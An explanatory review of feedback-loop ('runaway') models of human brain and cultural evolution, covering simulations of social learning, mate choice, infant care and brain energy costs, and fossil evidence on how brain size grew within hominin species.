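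The last condition is reproductive skew, the extent to which knowledgeable people have more children than others. Cumulative culture was most common when the skew parameter was around 0.01, and significantly less common at 0 or at 0.05. At 0.01, someone who knows 10 units more than the group average has about 10% more children than someone who knows 10 units less. At 0.05 the difference is 65%. Strong competition favours whoever knows most at the moment, who in a population with little knowledge to copy is an asocial learner with a big brain. Populations then lost the variation in social learning needed for selection, and many died out. The researchers connect low skew with mostly monogamous mating and shared childcare.

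Brains also shrank for a time in these simulations, when social learners replaced asocial ones. Social learners could manage with smaller brains because they acquired knowledge that others had worked out. Once most of the population learned socially, brains grew again. Muthukrishna and colleagues suggest that this may help explain evidence that human brains have shrunk over the past 10,000 to 20,000 years. The parallel is weak, because the simulated shrinkage accompanies a switch from asocial to social learning, and people had presumably relied on social learning since long before that period.

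A more important limit is that the simulation includes only part of the loop in the verbal theory. People can evolve to copy more often and to choose better people to copy, but a bigger brain does not make their copying more accurate. Transmission fidelity, the condition that matters most, stays fixed throughout each run. The researchers suspect that it would rise if it could evolve.

### Skills that compete for memory

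Markov and Markov modelled culture in more detail, giving each skill its own usefulness and its own size, meaning the memory it takes up. They began with a single group of 450 to 500 people who could invent only two kinds of behaviour: tricks, which gained their users a larger share of the group's food, and useless habits, such as some rituals, which wasted food. Anyone with enough free memory could copy a behaviour perfectly. To have a child, parents needed food equal to twice the child's brain volume, which meant 40 units at the starting volume of 20 and two more for each added unit of memory.

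Somebody invented a new behaviour every five or six years, but at first none lasted. An average behaviour needed one unit of memory, and the simulated people had only about 0.3. Mutation supplied this memory, and selection kept it low. Eventually someone with slightly more memory invented an effective behaviour that needed little memory. Others with enough memory copied it, took more of the food and raised more children. As average memory increased, more useful behaviours survived to be copied, and people with little memory fell further behind. Three useless behaviours also spread in the first 1,500 years of one run. They took up memory, but memory kept growing until it could hold useful behaviours as well.

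On average over ten runs, the size of the tricks that people remembered increased for about 15,000 years. Brains grew quickly during this period, then more slowly, and eventually stopped growing. Each extra unit of memory required the same amount of extra food, but was less useful than the last because people took longer to fill it.

Brains then became smaller. Some people always had a little free memory, enough for a small trick but too little for a large one, so small tricks spread faster. As they took over, large memories became harder to fill. Suppose someone learns one trick a year and has 20 units of memory. Tricks of size 2 fill it in 10 years, but tricks of size 0.5 take 40 years, longer than the simulation's average lifespan of 27. Selection then favoured less memory, which gave small tricks a further advantage. By the end of the run, at 70,000 years, people had smaller brains than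 at the peak but were better at using tricks, because the small tricks that survived did more for their size.

The number of different tricks in the population rose quickly and then levelled off, and the average person knew only about 4% of them. Markov and Markov accept that this is the reverse of the real record, in which culture changed slowly at first and quickly later. They attribute the difference to a simplification in the simulation, where people cannot improve a trick or combine it with another, so a good trick never leads to a better one.

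They still offer the decline as a tentative explanation of why brains grew while stone tools hardly changed, then stopped growing when culture sped up. But the same simplification may have contributed to the decline. If skills could build on one another, new complex skills might keep appearing, and a large memory might stay worth having. The simulated dates also can't be applied to human evolution, because the researchers chose high mutation rates and powerful tricks so that populations would settle within 70,000 years.

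### Competition between groups

The researchers then added hunting skills, which benefit the whole group but burden the memory of each individual who learns them. They varied competition by changing how large a group could grow before it split. The outcome depended on which skills people could invent.

| Skills people can invent | One group, no competition | Many small groups, strong competition |
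|---|---|---|
| Tricks | brains grow | brains grow less |
| Hunting skills | no growth | brains grow most |
| Both | brains grow | brains grow |

Tricks only change who gets the food, so a group of tricksters must support large brains with no more food than its rivals. Hunting skills bring a group more food at other groups' expense, but they made no difference in simulations without rival groups, because the population already used all the food available. When people could invent both, growth started at every level of competition. Markov and Markov think early *Homo* was in this position, because scavenging and hunting large animals required cooperation, while less violence within groups made tricks more useful.

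In a further experiment, simulated people began with no ability to copy and had to evolve it. Perfect copying required 30 units of brain volume. Where groups competed strongly and hunting skills were available, copying became about 90% reliable, which added roughly 27 units to brains that had started at 20. The size of that increase follows directly from the requirement the researchers set, so the finding is that copying evolved despite it. The researchers suggest that language had a similar role, since it needs a lot of brain tissue but makes complex skills almost as easy to pass on as simple ones.

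Preserving skills also mattered more than inventing them. Tripling the population led to larger brains and a richer culture, but tripling the rate of invention left brains slightly smaller. When the researchers increased the average lifespan from 27 to 52 years, the average person knew 36 or 37 skills instead of 16 or 17, and brains grew much more.

### Thresholds, growth and ceilings

All three simulations have a threshold that populations must pass before growth begins, a period when brains and culture drive each other, and a ceiling.

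| Model | What growth needs to start | What holds it back |
|---|---|---|
| Gavrilets and Vose | mutations for learning ability and capacity together | lower survival, and a maximum set in the program |
| Muthukrishna and colleagues | accurate copying and enough knowledge to copy | a death rate that rises with the square of brain size |
| Markov and Markov | a useful skill small enough for someone to remember | food needed for each child, and time needed to fill a memory |

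In these simulations, the gain changes as the abilities grow, whereas in the two-ability equations it was the same at every level. When the abilities are near zero, a little more memory brings no benefit because there is nothing to remember, so the gain is below one. It rises above one when there are skills to learn, and falls again as the drawbacks increase. A population's abilities can therefore barely change for a very long time and then grow rapidly without any change in climate or food.

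This could explain the long gap between the first stone tools and the growth of the brain, but the match is poor. In the simulations by Gavrilets and Vose, nobody copies anybody during the dormant phase, whereas stone toolmakers probably did learn from each other. The gap also lasted more than a million years, about twice the longest typical wait in the model.

The two models that start from nothing and trace the growth over time give the clearest evidence of whether it was a runaway in the strict sense. In these models, a small chance improvement led to much larger ones, which did not happen in Woensdregt and colleagues' simulation of language and mind-reading.

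Muthukrishna and colleagues mostly compare populations at the end of their runs, which is weaker evidence because a loop that always settles could also produce a sharp rise in brain size as fidelity approaches 100%. In the two-ability equations, raising both links from 0.9 to 0.99 increases the final level from 10r to 100r, although the gain stays below one. Their stronger evidence is that cumulative culture evolved under a wider range of settings when populations began with social learning. In the same equations, a loop with a gain below one ends at the same level wherever it starts. If identical settings lead to different outcomes, the gain must have exceeded one somewhere between those outcomes.

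### How much the modellers assumed

All three teams assumed both links in the loop by making knowledge or skills increase reproductive success and making brain tissue necessary for acquiring them. The simulations could then test only whether these links were strong enough to overcome the drawbacks, using numbers that nobody had measured in hominins. Markov and Markov say that they chose most of their numbers arbitrarily. They also argue that the conclusion is robust because two very different models, theirs and the one by Muthukrishna and colleagues, produced it independently. This agreement makes the result less likely to depend on details such as whether groups compete for food, but the result could still be wrong if an assumption that both models share is wrong.

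However, the assumptions did not guarantee a runaway. Hunting skills did not start one without competition between groups, inaccurate copying prevented cumulative culture, and strong competition for births reduced social learning. These results suggest conditions that researchers could look for in the past, such as accurate copying before the brain grew.

The largest assumption in Muthukrishna and colleagues' model is that one number can represent a brain's size, complexity and organisation. A bigger brain stores more and is better at asocial learning, even if it evolved because of social learning. Selection for one ability therefore automatically improves the others. Knowledge is also a single number, so a unit of toolmaking is interchangeable with a unit of social skill. This means the model can't show whether toolmaking made language more valuable.

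Gavrilets and Vose come closer to modeling two abilities that reinforce each other, because in their model learning ability and capacity are each useless without the other. But both are parts of learning. None of the three models includes separate abilities for causal reasoning, language and reading other minds, each with its own burden and its own effect on the others.

A result from Markov and Markov shows that two abilities can increase together without being mutually reinforcing. In a single simulated group without rivals, hunting skills were useless, and they never spread when they were the only skills available. When people could also invent social tricks for competing over food, that competition drove memory upwards, and hunting skills spread into the extra memory. The hunting skills contributed nothing to this growth, but someone who measured only the outcome would find that both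 kinds of skill had increased, and might conclude that each had made the other more valuable.

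## Models of rivalry, infant care and energy costs

In Gavrilets and Vose's simulation, social tricks were valuable because they helped males beat other males. Richard Alexander's account of human evolution, in which other people became the main threat, depends on the same kind of rivalry. In 2005, Mark Flinn, David Geary and Carol Ward developed his argument as a theory of arms races between coalitions.

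Unlike other hazards, rivals keep improving. A good snare keeps catching hares, but a clever bluff fails once other people learn to see through it. Each gain in cleverness therefore raises the standard for everyone else.

In a simple model of such a race, pairs of people compete for food worth 100 units. The chance of winning depends only on the difference in cleverness, and a lead of one unit wins 73% of contests. When everyone is equally clever, a small increase in one person's cleverness brings in food at a rate of 25 units per unit of cleverness, whether the general level is 0 or 10. A brain with cleverness x uses 5x² units of food, so a small increase uses food at a rate of 10x. Cleverness stops rising at x = 2.5, where these two rates are equal. Everyone then uses about 31 units of food on cleverness and still wins half the contests, as they would have if everyone had stayed at zero.

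Rivalry in this example keeps the reward for extra cleverness from falling but doesn't raise it, so it would act like the steady influence r in the two-ability equations. For the race to speed up, a given lead has to become more valuable as people become cleverer. This could happen under Alexander's theory that groups grew larger and more cooperative to keep up with threatening neighbours. Larger groups contain more possible alliances, and alliances can combine into bigger ones, so skill at managing them may have become more valuable as people got better at it. Nobody has measured how steeply its value rose.

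*Runaway Social Selection in Human Evolution*, which restated the theory in 2022, describes six settings for the process. People compete directly, choose friends and allies, choose mates, care for infants who signal their needs, learn from a growing culture, and fight or outcompete other groups. People who seem honest and generous attract better allies, which rewards both generosity and skill at telling real generosity from fake. The paper also argues that skills carry over between settings, since someone who can judge a suitor's sincerity can probably judge an ally's.

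The paper acknowledges a common criticism, that the theory lacks concrete evidence for the processes it describes. It proposes testing each link in small-scale societies, and accepts that the theory would fail for any setting in which the process does not occur or does not affect reproductive success. Such studies could show that social skill is rewarded now, among people with modern minds, but not how strongly it was rewarded a million years ago. Ben‐Dor and Barkai point out that archaeology offers no measure of how much hominins manipulated one another. The 2022 paper also suggests that cooking or richer foods first made bigger brains possible, in which case rivalry created a demand for intelligence but diet supplied the energy.

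### The direction of mate choice

Fisher's runaway depends on offspring inheriting genes for a trait together with genes for preferring it. Suppose some peahens prefer long tails. Their sons tend to inherit long tails from their fathers, while their daughters tend to inherit the preference, so the genes for both become concentrated in the same families. When long-tailed males father more young, the preference spreads along with the tail, which gives long tails a further advantage. The process ends when the tail harms survival too much.

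Russell Lande and Mark Kirkpatrick worked out the mathematics in the early 1980s. In a simplified version of Lande's model, z is the average tail length, measured from the length that is best for survival, and p is the average preference, with negative values meaning that females prefer short tails. The pressure on tail length is

s = p − 0.5z

because preference pushes tails away from the best length and survival pulls them back. Tail length changes at the rate s, and the preference changes with it at the rate hs, where h measures how strongly the genes for the two are associated. The pressure s therefore changes at the rate (h − 0.5)s. It dies away if h is below 0.5 and grows if h is above it.

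| h | Gain (2h) | Starting preference | Tail length, starting from 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | settles at 4 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 3 | settles at 12 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | −1 | settles at −4 |
| 0.75 | 1.5 | 1 | lengthens without limit |
| 0.75 | 1.5 | −1 | shortens without limit |

When the gain is below one, the population can settle at any tail length, depending on where it started. When the gain is above one, the starting preference determines whether tails grow or shrink. In either case the direction is arbitrary, so a population that happened to prefer less intelligent mates would have become less intelligent. Ben‐Dor and Barkai see this as the weakness of theories that rely on runaway alone.

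In *The Mating Mind* (2000), the psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued that creativity and other mental abilities evolved partly through mate choice, as courtship displays that revealed a person's fitness. This gives the process a direction. If only a healthy brain can produce a good joke, people who prefer funny partners will have healthier children than people who prefer dull ones. But a preference that spreads for this reason does not need a runaway process to sustain it. Evidence that wit is a reliable signal would therefore support Miller's account of displays but would not show whether the gain ever exceeded one.

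Human mating also differs from the mating systems in which biologists usually find Fisher's process. As *Runaway Social Selection in Human Evolution* notes, both sexes display, both choose, and couples often stay together to raise children. Mutual choice helps explain why women and men are both intelligent, whereas only the peacock has the train. However, the reward for being attractive is probably smaller in people, because a man in a lasting couple mainly gains a better partner, while an attractive peacock can father the young of many females. The paper leaves open what would stop such a process in people, but suggests that they might become too choosy to find a mate, or so generous that they harmed their own interests.

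### Helpless infants and clever parents

Piantadosi and Kidd (2016), in *Extraordinary intelligence and the care of infants*, modelled the feedback loop between large-brained infants and intelligent parents using the probabilities of surviving birth and surviving childhood. Earlier birth is safer for a child with a large head, but it lengthens the childhood the child has to survive.

They give the two chances as

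survival at birth = 1/(1 + e^−(5.48 − H))

survival through childhood = e^(−0.4M/I)

H is the radius of the baby's head at birth in centimetres, typically 5.48 for a human newborn. M is the number of months from birth to maturity, and I is the parents' intelligence. Doubling the parents' intelligence halves the rate at which children die. The constant 0.4 sets the general level of danger in childhood.

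A growth curve connects the two equations by giving the head's size at each age. Piantadosi and Kidd set the parents' intelligence equal to R, the radius of the child's fully grown head, when mapping the chances of survival. This is reasonable if parents and children have similar brains. Multiplying the two chances gives the share of children who reach maturity. The columns show the age at birth in months since conception.

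| Adult head radius | Born at 6 months | 9 months | 12 months | 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 cm | 27% | 36% | 44% | 69% |
| 8.4 cm | 52% | 52% | 17% | 6% |
| 10 cm | 58% | 50% | 6% | 1% |

Children with small heads do best when born late, while those with the largest heads do best when born early. A larger head improves survival for children born at six months of gestation but lowers it for those born at twelve.

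The equations give the exact condition for larger heads to be favoured. If P is the chance of surviving birth, a small increase in head size helps when

0.4M/R² > (1 − P) × H/R

The left side is the benefit of more intelligent parents and the right side is the added danger at birth. For an adult head radius of 8.4 cm, typical of people today, the benefit is 0.077 and the added danger is 0.0003 for birth at six months. The two are nearly equal at nine months, at 0.060 and 0.057, and by twelve months they are 0.043 and 0.59. Earlier birth increases the benefit and reduces the added danger, so early birth and large heads reinforce each other.

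Piantadosi and Kidd then simulated populations of 1,000 individuals for 100 generations. Children inherited the average of their parents' traits with random changes, and changes in head size usually came with matching changes in intelligence. Populations that began with large enough brains and early enough births evolved still larger brains and still earlier births. Others evolved towards small brains and late births. The same settings led to opposite outcomes from different starting points, so this loop does have a gain above one. Like Fisher's loop, it doesn't explain why human ancestors started on the side that led to large brains. Piantadosi and Kidd suggest that environmental pressures proposed by other theories may have brought them there.

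The growth curve is a weak part of the model. Piantadosi and Kidd fitted it to measurements from the first 13 weeks after birth, and on this curve every head reaches 99% of its adult size about 19.6 months after conception. Childhood in the model therefore lasts less than a year after a nine-month pregnancy, and large brains take no longer to grow than small ones. The equations also leave out food. Because brain tissue uses no energy in the model, the equations, taken to their limit, favour birth at conception and a head of unlimited size.

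#### The evidence from weaning

If care for helpless young favours intelligence, primates with more helpless young should be more intelligent. Piantadosi and Kidd tested this in 23 primate genera, excluding humans. They measured helplessness by weaning age and took intelligence scores from an earlier analysis that combined many laboratory tests. Genera that weaned later tended to have higher intelligence scores (rank correlation 0.62), and the association remained after they allowed for how closely the genera were related. They then controlled for 18 measures of brain and body size, one at a time. Weaning age still predicted intelligence in 16 of these analyses and narrowly missed statistical significance in the other two.

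Weaning age is a doubtful measure of helplessness, though, because an infant ape can cling to its mother soon after birth yet nurse for years. Long nursing also gives the young more time to learn, so the same correlation could arise if intelligence evolved for foraging and slow growth gave it time to develop. The test can support the link between care and intelligence, but it cannot measure the gain because it includes no species that went through a runaway.

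Piantadosi and Kidd also cite studies of mothers today. In California, mothers with at least 13 years of education lost about half as many infants as those with 11 years or fewer, and in developing countries each extra year of a mother's education was associated with roughly 8% fewer deaths among children under five. Education is a poor measure of inherited intelligence because it also affects income, medical knowledge and access to doctors.

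Other researchers disagreed about the theory in Scientific American's *Does a Newborn's Helplessness Hold the Key to Human Smarts?* Robin Dunbar argued that changes in child-rearing are a consequence of greater intelligence rather than its cause, and that intelligence evolves to cope with upheavals in the environment. The weaning data cannot rule this out. Chet Sherwood said that the model formalises an idea anthropologists had long discussed. Wenda Trevathan thought the model oversimplified the relationship between parents' intelligence and infants' survival, though she agreed that helpless infants had a huge effect on human evolution.

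Dean Falk argued that walking upright changed the brain's control of movement and made infants helpless millions of years before brains began to grow. If so, large heads did not cause the first increase in helplessness. This conflicts with the loop as Piantadosi and Kidd describe it, but it might also explain what started the loop, which their model does not. If infants were already helpless, their parents would have benefited from intelligence before brains grew, and large heads could have become part of the loop later.

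Owen Lovejoy, who edited the paper for the journal, was more favourable. He told Scientific American that humans are so unusual that some form of runaway must have been active. But a feedback loop that settles could also have made them very unusual.

### The energy that brains use

Mauricio González-Forero and Andy Gardner (2018) built their model around the brain's energy needs. It follows a female from birth as she divides her energy between her brain, her reproductive tissue and the rest of her body. Maintaining a kilogram of brain takes 313 megajoules a year, about ten times as much as a kilogram of most other tissue, so a 1.3 kg brain uses about 270 kilocalories a day. She uses part of that energy to learn and remember skills that help her obtain more food.

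The female in the model gets food by solving four kinds of problem. In ecological problems she works alone against the environment, for example by finding or processing food. In cooperative ones she works with a partner of the same age. In the other two she competes, either alone against another individual or with a partner against another pair. The model's settings fix how much of her effort goes into each kind and how quickly extra skill stops being useful.

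González-Forero and Gardner searched for the mix of challenges that best reproduced the adult brain and body sizes of each hominin species. For modern humans it was 60% ecological, 30% cooperative and 10% competition between pairs, with no competition between individuals. For Neanderthals it was 80% ecological and 20% cooperative. To reproduce the larger-brained species, the model also had to assume that individuals who already knew a lot still gained from learning more.

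In these models, a hard environment favours a larger brain because someone who works alone depends entirely on her own skills. More cooperation leads to smaller brains because she can rely on her partner's skills and save the energy a larger brain would use. Competition starts arms races in brain size, but they do not produce stable, human-sized brains and bodies once individuals have to feed the extra tissue. The small example of rivalry above has the same problem, since everyone puts more energy into cleverness while the total amount of food stays the same.

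Culture enters the model only as a possible explanation for why the returns on skill fall slowly. In a population that has accumulated a lot of knowledge, a skilled adult can keep learning useful things from others. But the model doesn't simulate people copying each other or a growing stock of knowledge. Because the researchers set the returns on skill themselves, the model can show how culture might affect brain size but not how bigger brains might enrich culture. It therefore cannot test whether the two reinforced each other in a runaway process.

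### Brain growth without direct selection

González-Forero (2024), in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, adapted the model to follow evolution step by step instead of calculating only its endpoint. The adapted model reproduced the adult brain and body sizes of six species of *Homo* and, less accurately, those of *Australopithecus afarensis*.

The run for modern humans begins with individuals about the size of australopiths, who mostly cooperate to get food. When the settings change to those for modern humans, the same genes immediately produce adults with brains of about 0.6 kg, close to those of *Homo habilis*. Genetic evolution then increases brain mass to about 1.3 kg and body mass from about 30 to 50 kg. Females become fertile later but are more fertile as adults.

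González-Forero found that none of this growth came from direct selection for brain size. A trait is under direct selection if changing it alone would change an individual's number of offspring. Total selection also counts effects that arise when one trait influences another as the body develops. In this model, everyone has the same chance of survival at every age, and fertility depends only on pre-ovulatory follicles, the sacs in which eggs mature just before release. A larger brain with the same number of follicles would therefore bring no extra children.

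The brain grows because its size is genetically correlated with the number of follicles. Suppose a mutation makes a girl put more energy into her brain. She has fewer follicles in her teens, because the energy went elsewhere, but her skills later bring in more food, and she has more follicles at 30. If the later increase outweighs the earlier loss, the mutation spreads and the average brain gets larger. In simplified form, González-Forero's equation is

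change in brain size = mutation rate × sum over all ages of (correlation of brain size with follicles at that age × effect of those follicles on reproduction)

If every correlation is zero, brain size does not evolve. A hard environment and long-lasting returns on skill matter because they make brain size correlate positively with later follicles. Having more follicles is an advantage with or without these conditions.

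González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025), in *Why did the human brain size evolve?*, conclude that large brains in the model are a by-product of selection for fertility. This is less surprising than it sounds because, as they acknowledge, the lack of direct selection on the brain follows necessarily from the assumptions about survival and fertility. Total selection usually favoured larger brains early in the run and turned slightly against them towards the end. Biologists who say that selection favoured clever foragers usually mean that cleverness brought in food and food allowed more children. That is a claim about total selection, and it is consistent with the model's results during the early growth.

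The model's match with the fossils is also less impressive than the number of species suggests. Of its 26 parameters, researchers estimated 12 from data and adjusted others by hand to fit patterns of human growth. They chose values for the three that set the mix of problems because those values gave the right adult brain and body sizes, so reproducing those sizes is not an independent test. The path to those sizes is a better test because nobody fitted it, and González-Forero and Gómez-Robles report several failures there. In the model, *Homo heidelbergensis* reaches its final brain size much too early, and the brain of *Homo habilis* swings between 400 and almost 1,000 grams before it settles.

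They also know of no data on how hominins divided their effort between the four kinds of problem. The claim that cooperation shrinks brains deserves particular caution because it depends on partners being the same age and able to do each other's thinking. In Markov and Markov's simulations, however, cooperative hunting favoured larger brains when groups competed.

The outcome also depends on the starting genes. Under the settings for modern humans, one set of ancestors evolves human-sized brains while another, with small bodies, loses its brain almost completely. This difference suggests that energy, body size and skill reinforce one another during the run, but it is uncertain evidence for a feedback loop because González-Forero attributes it to limits on which genetic changes are possible. He says his approach illustrates why large brains could have evolved but has not established why they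 did. A run now takes about four minutes instead of three days, which should make it practical to compare many versions of the model with the data.

### One-off problems and growing problems

The models so far differ in what makes intelligence valuable. Ben‐Dor and Barkai ask whether that value could have kept increasing for two million years. They distinguish problems that arise once from those that hominins make harder for the next generation by solving them. The spread of grassland in Africa is an example of the first kind. Hominins who moved into open country had to adapt, but once they had adapted, the same grassland required no further change.

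They pose five questions for any theory of a growing problem and compare theories of social and cultural feedback with their own theory about the depletion of large prey.

| Question | Social and cultural feedback | Shrinking prey |
|---|---|---|
| Did the problem persist, and what kept it growing in one direction? | it persisted, but knowledge can be lost as well as gained | large animals breed too slowly to replace those killed |
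| Did hominins' own activity enlarge it? | yes, by adding skills and social complexity | yes, by hunting |
| Why did it affect hominins, and which traits did it change? | it affected the species that built the culture, but need not lead to smaller stone tools | it affected hunters of the largest prey, and favoured better weapons, wider travel, longer learning and cooperation |
| Can researchers measure it without using the traits it is meant to explain? | rarely, though population size is an exception | partly, from animal bones |
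| What supplied the energy? | the theories rarely identify a source | fat and meat from large animals |

In the cultural models, culture grows when populations are large, dense and well connected, because people then gain knowledge faster than they lose it. Ben‐Dor and Barkai's main objection is that this feedback does not explain the direction of change, since something outside the loop has to create those conditions. They conclude that culture amplified changes that began elsewhere, by preserving and spreading whatever solutions people found. They raise the same objection to the theory that an increasingly variable climate favoured flexible minds, because swings in both directions do not add up to a trend.

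Their comparison favours a theory they have defended since 2021. They accept each theory's premises and ask only whether it could explain a long trend, leaving the evidence that hominins caused the decline in prey to their other papers. By their own count, the prey-decline theory answers four questions fully and one in part. The partial answer is on measurement, since bones at a camp show which animals hunters chose to bring home as well as which were available. They also admit a tension in their answer about energy, because hunters were depleting the animals that fed the growing brain. Better hunting of small prey had to make up for the loss, but they do not calculate in this comparison whether it could.

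The cultural modellers have a good answer to Ben‐Dor and Barkai's objection about direction. In the simulation by Muthukrishna and colleagues, knowledge allows groups to grow, so population size is part of the feedback loop. Change also has a direction, because knowledge helps people survive. Ben‐Dor and Barkai accept that culture can produce lasting trends through competition between groups and new combinations of old skills, and that it becomes part of the environment once it changes diets and death rates. Their objection is stronger against transmission fidelity and the richness of the environment, which the simulation takes as inputs and does not explain.

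A similar reply is possible on energy, because the hunting skills in Markov and Markov's simulations help supply energy to the brains that remember them. The simulations do not show that real landscapes contained enough food, but that is also an open question for the shrinking-prey explanation.

The two theories could also both be right. Shrinking prey could have been an outside influence, and a cultural loop could have amplified its effect without running away. Ben‐Dor and Barkai reject a cultural loop that needed only a starting push. They propose a test based on the order of events. If shrinking prey drove the process, the animals in any one region should become smaller before the tools change in the way the theory predicts. If the tools changed without an earlier decline in prey size, that would count against their theory, and a self-sustaining cultural loop could explain the change.

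## Brain size in fossils and the genetic record

With enough dated skulls, researchers can check whether brains grew as expected in a runaway, but they cannot tell from fossils whether hominins ever met the conditions that set one off in the simulations. For example, a runaway might start with a brain of 450 cm³, about the size of an australopith's, and double the added volume in every interval.

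| Interval | Added volume | Total volume | Growth since the last interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 cm³ | 460 cm³ | 2% |
| 2 | 20 cm³ | 470 cm³ | 2% |
| 3 | 40 cm³ | 490 cm³ | 4% |
| 4 | 80 cm³ | 530 cm³ | 8% |
| 5 | 160 cm³ | 610 cm³ | 15% |
| 6 | 320 cm³ | 770 cm³ | 26% |
| 7 | 640 cm³ | 1,090 cm³ | 42% |

In this runaway, brain size grows at least in proportion to its current value until something limits it, whereas growth in a loop with a gain below one slows as the loop settles. Researchers usually plot the logarithm of brain volume, so growth at a constant percentage rate appears as a straight line. On such a plot, the runaway's curve gets steeper before it reaches its limit.

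### Stasis, random walks and trends

Brain size can also increase across a series of skulls by chance. In a random walk, each step is as likely to go down as up, but the steps can still add up to a large change. In stasis, size varies around a fixed average. In directional change, the average step is up or down.

Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, distinguished steady trends, random walks and stasis by comparing brain sizes at every pair of dates in a series. When the time between two dates is 100 times longer, the typical difference in brain size is 100 times larger under a steady trend, 10 times larger under a random walk, and unchanged under stasis.

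He combined 14 earlier studies into a series of 233 skulls from the past 3.2 million years. He left out juveniles, the heavy-jawed relatives of the australopiths and two small-brained late species. When he grouped the skulls into blocks of 100,000 years, roughly the error in their estimated ages, he found four phases. Brain size was stable until about 2.0 million years ago, increased until 1.5 million, was stable again until 0.7 million, and then increased until near the end of the last ice age. The result depended on the length of the blocks.

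| Length of block | 3.2–2.0 million years ago | 2.0–1.5 million | 1.5–0.7 million | 0.7–0.01 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 years | stasis | random walk | stasis | random walk |
| 100,000 years | stasis | increase | stasis | increase |
| 200,000 years | random walk | increase | random walk | increase |

Without grouping, the results mostly show stasis. Ben‐Dor and Barkai note that a weak but persistent pressure would produce this pattern. If a trend adds one unit per step while random changes of about ten units push in either direction, the trend overtakes the accumulated random changes only after about 100 steps. Such a trend is therefore visible only in long blocks.

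The stable period from 1.5 to 0.7 million years ago, about 32,000 generations, is harder to reconcile with a single runaway. Either brains would have had to reach a limit that later rose, perhaps because hominins found more food, or the gain would have had to fall below one and rise again. Stone tools also changed little for much of this time. A stalled loop between brains and culture could explain this, but so could a common outside cause. Gingerich found nothing in the records of climate, animals or hominin behaviour that simply explained the turning points.

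The timing of the phases is also uncertain. In Gingerich's tests, the first increase could have begun as early as 2.3 million years ago. Shultz, Nelson and Dunbar (2012), in *Hominin cognitive evolution*, found jumps at about 1.8 million, 1 million and 100,000 years ago, along with gradual growth within *Homo erectus* and *Homo sapiens*. Their middle jump falls inside Gingerich's second period of stasis. Godfrey and Jacobs (1981), in *Gradual, autocatalytic and punctuational models of hominid brain evolution*, had already compared self-feeding growth with steady growth and growth in bursts, and called their comparison "a cautionary tale".

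### Whether the pace needs a loop

In a straight-line fit to all of Gingerich's data, the natural logarithm of brain volume rises by 0.416 per million years. At that rate, brain volume doubles about every 1.7 million years (ln 2 / 0.416, where ln 2 is about 0.693). If a generation lasts 25 years, the growth per generation is about 0.001% (0.416 × 25/1,000,000), so a brain of 1,000 cm³ would gain about 0.01 cm³.

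This average includes the long periods of stasis. If the whole increase took place in the two growth phases, which together lasted about 1.2 million years, the rate during them was about 0.003% per generation.

In 2018, Du, Zipkin and colleagues, in *Pattern and process in hominin brain size evolution are scale-dependent*, calculated how much growth ordinary selection would produce. Their formula is

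growth factor = (1 + βe)^t

where β is the strength of selection, e measures how readily the trait responds, and t is the number of generations. They set β at 0.28, the median from studies of selection on several traits at once. At that strength, an individual with a brain 10% larger than average has about 2.8% more offspring. With e at 0.006% and 11,110 generations, or 300,000 years, brains grow by a factor of 1.2. Selection that continued at this strength for two million years would more than triple them.

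This calculation involves no feedback loop, but it also produces constant percentage growth, so a straight line on a logarithmic plot is not enough by itself to indicate a runaway. Du and colleagues found that brains within lineages grew more slowly than the formula predicts in every interval except the one from 1.7 to 1.4 million years ago. β would have to be about half as large to match the average growth they observed. They concluded that selection for larger brains came in episodes, separated by periods of stasis or random change too brief to appear in the fossil record.

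Their value for e also seems very low. Gingerich puts the standard deviation of brain size in living people at about 10% of the mean. If half of the variance were inherited, e would be about 0.5% by the standard formula, and selection with a β of 0.28 would triple the brain in about 800 generations. The real increase took far longer, so its slowness is more puzzling than its speed.

*Evolving a Field* notes that the idea of rapid brain growth in *Homo* is intuitively appealing and widespread, but that researchers need to compare the rate with what random change and other modes of evolution would produce. The pace of growth in these figures gives no reason to infer positive feedback. A feedback loop might still explain why selection repeatedly favored larger brains.

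### Growth within species

The average brain size of all hominins can increase without brain size increasing within any species, if a new species appears with an unusually large brain or a small-brained species dies out. The feedback loops in the models operate within populations, so they would explain little of the trend if most of it came from species appearing and dying out.

Du and colleagues separated these sources of the increase in brain size using fossils from 3.2 to 0.5 million years ago. Growth within lineages accounted for 88% of the increase when they grouped the fossils into fewer species, and 64% when they divided them into more. Most of the rest came from the appearance of early *Homo* around two million years ago and the later disappearance of smaller-brained hominins.

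In *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*, Ian Tattersall disagrees with explanations based on social or other processes within species. He argues that these should have made brain size grow smoothly, whereas the record contains repeated periods of stasis, both in particular regions and across the Old World. This is a good objection to a feedback loop that ran at the same strength everywhere, but it is weaker against the loops in the simulations, which can stall when a population is small or loses knowledge.

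Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, reached the same conclusion as Du and colleagues by a different method. They used 285 measurements of cranial capacity and repeated each analysis 1,000 times with different plausible dates, body masses and family trees. They found that brains grew within species over time and that new species kept their ancestors' gains. Once they allowed for body mass, they found no separate trend from one species to the next.

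### Whether growth sped up

Püschel and colleagues also found that brains grew faster in later species. Among the species with more than ten skulls, the correlation between the rate of growth and how recently the species lived was 0.74, or 0.9 without Neanderthals, whose brains grew fastest. They link this acceleration to positive feedback between brain size and social life, culture, technology or language.

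An earlier study, *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* (Miller, Barton and Nunn, 2019), compared hominins with other primates. It predicted that a primate with our body mass and ancestry would have a brain volume of 438 millilitres. The human volume in its data is 1,478 millilitres, 238% larger. The study then fitted four models to how hominin brains departed from such predictions over time. The models are scored on fit, with a penalty for complexity, and lower scores are better.

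| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Accelerating change with an upward trend | −23.4 |
| Accelerating change without a trend | −21.9 |
| Steady upward trend | −17.6 |
| Random walk | −14.6 |

The margin between the top two models is small, so this comparison provides limited evidence for an upward trend. The evidence that change sped up is stronger, though it comes from only about ten hominin species.

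A runaway process would be expected to make brain growth accelerate, so acceleration counts against a loop settling under constant outside pressure. But an outside pressure that kept increasing could also have caused it, such as the decline in prey size in Ben‐Dor and Barkai's theory. Du and colleagues found that steady growth fitted their data best, but they did not test an accelerating model, and their fossils end before the largest brains appeared.

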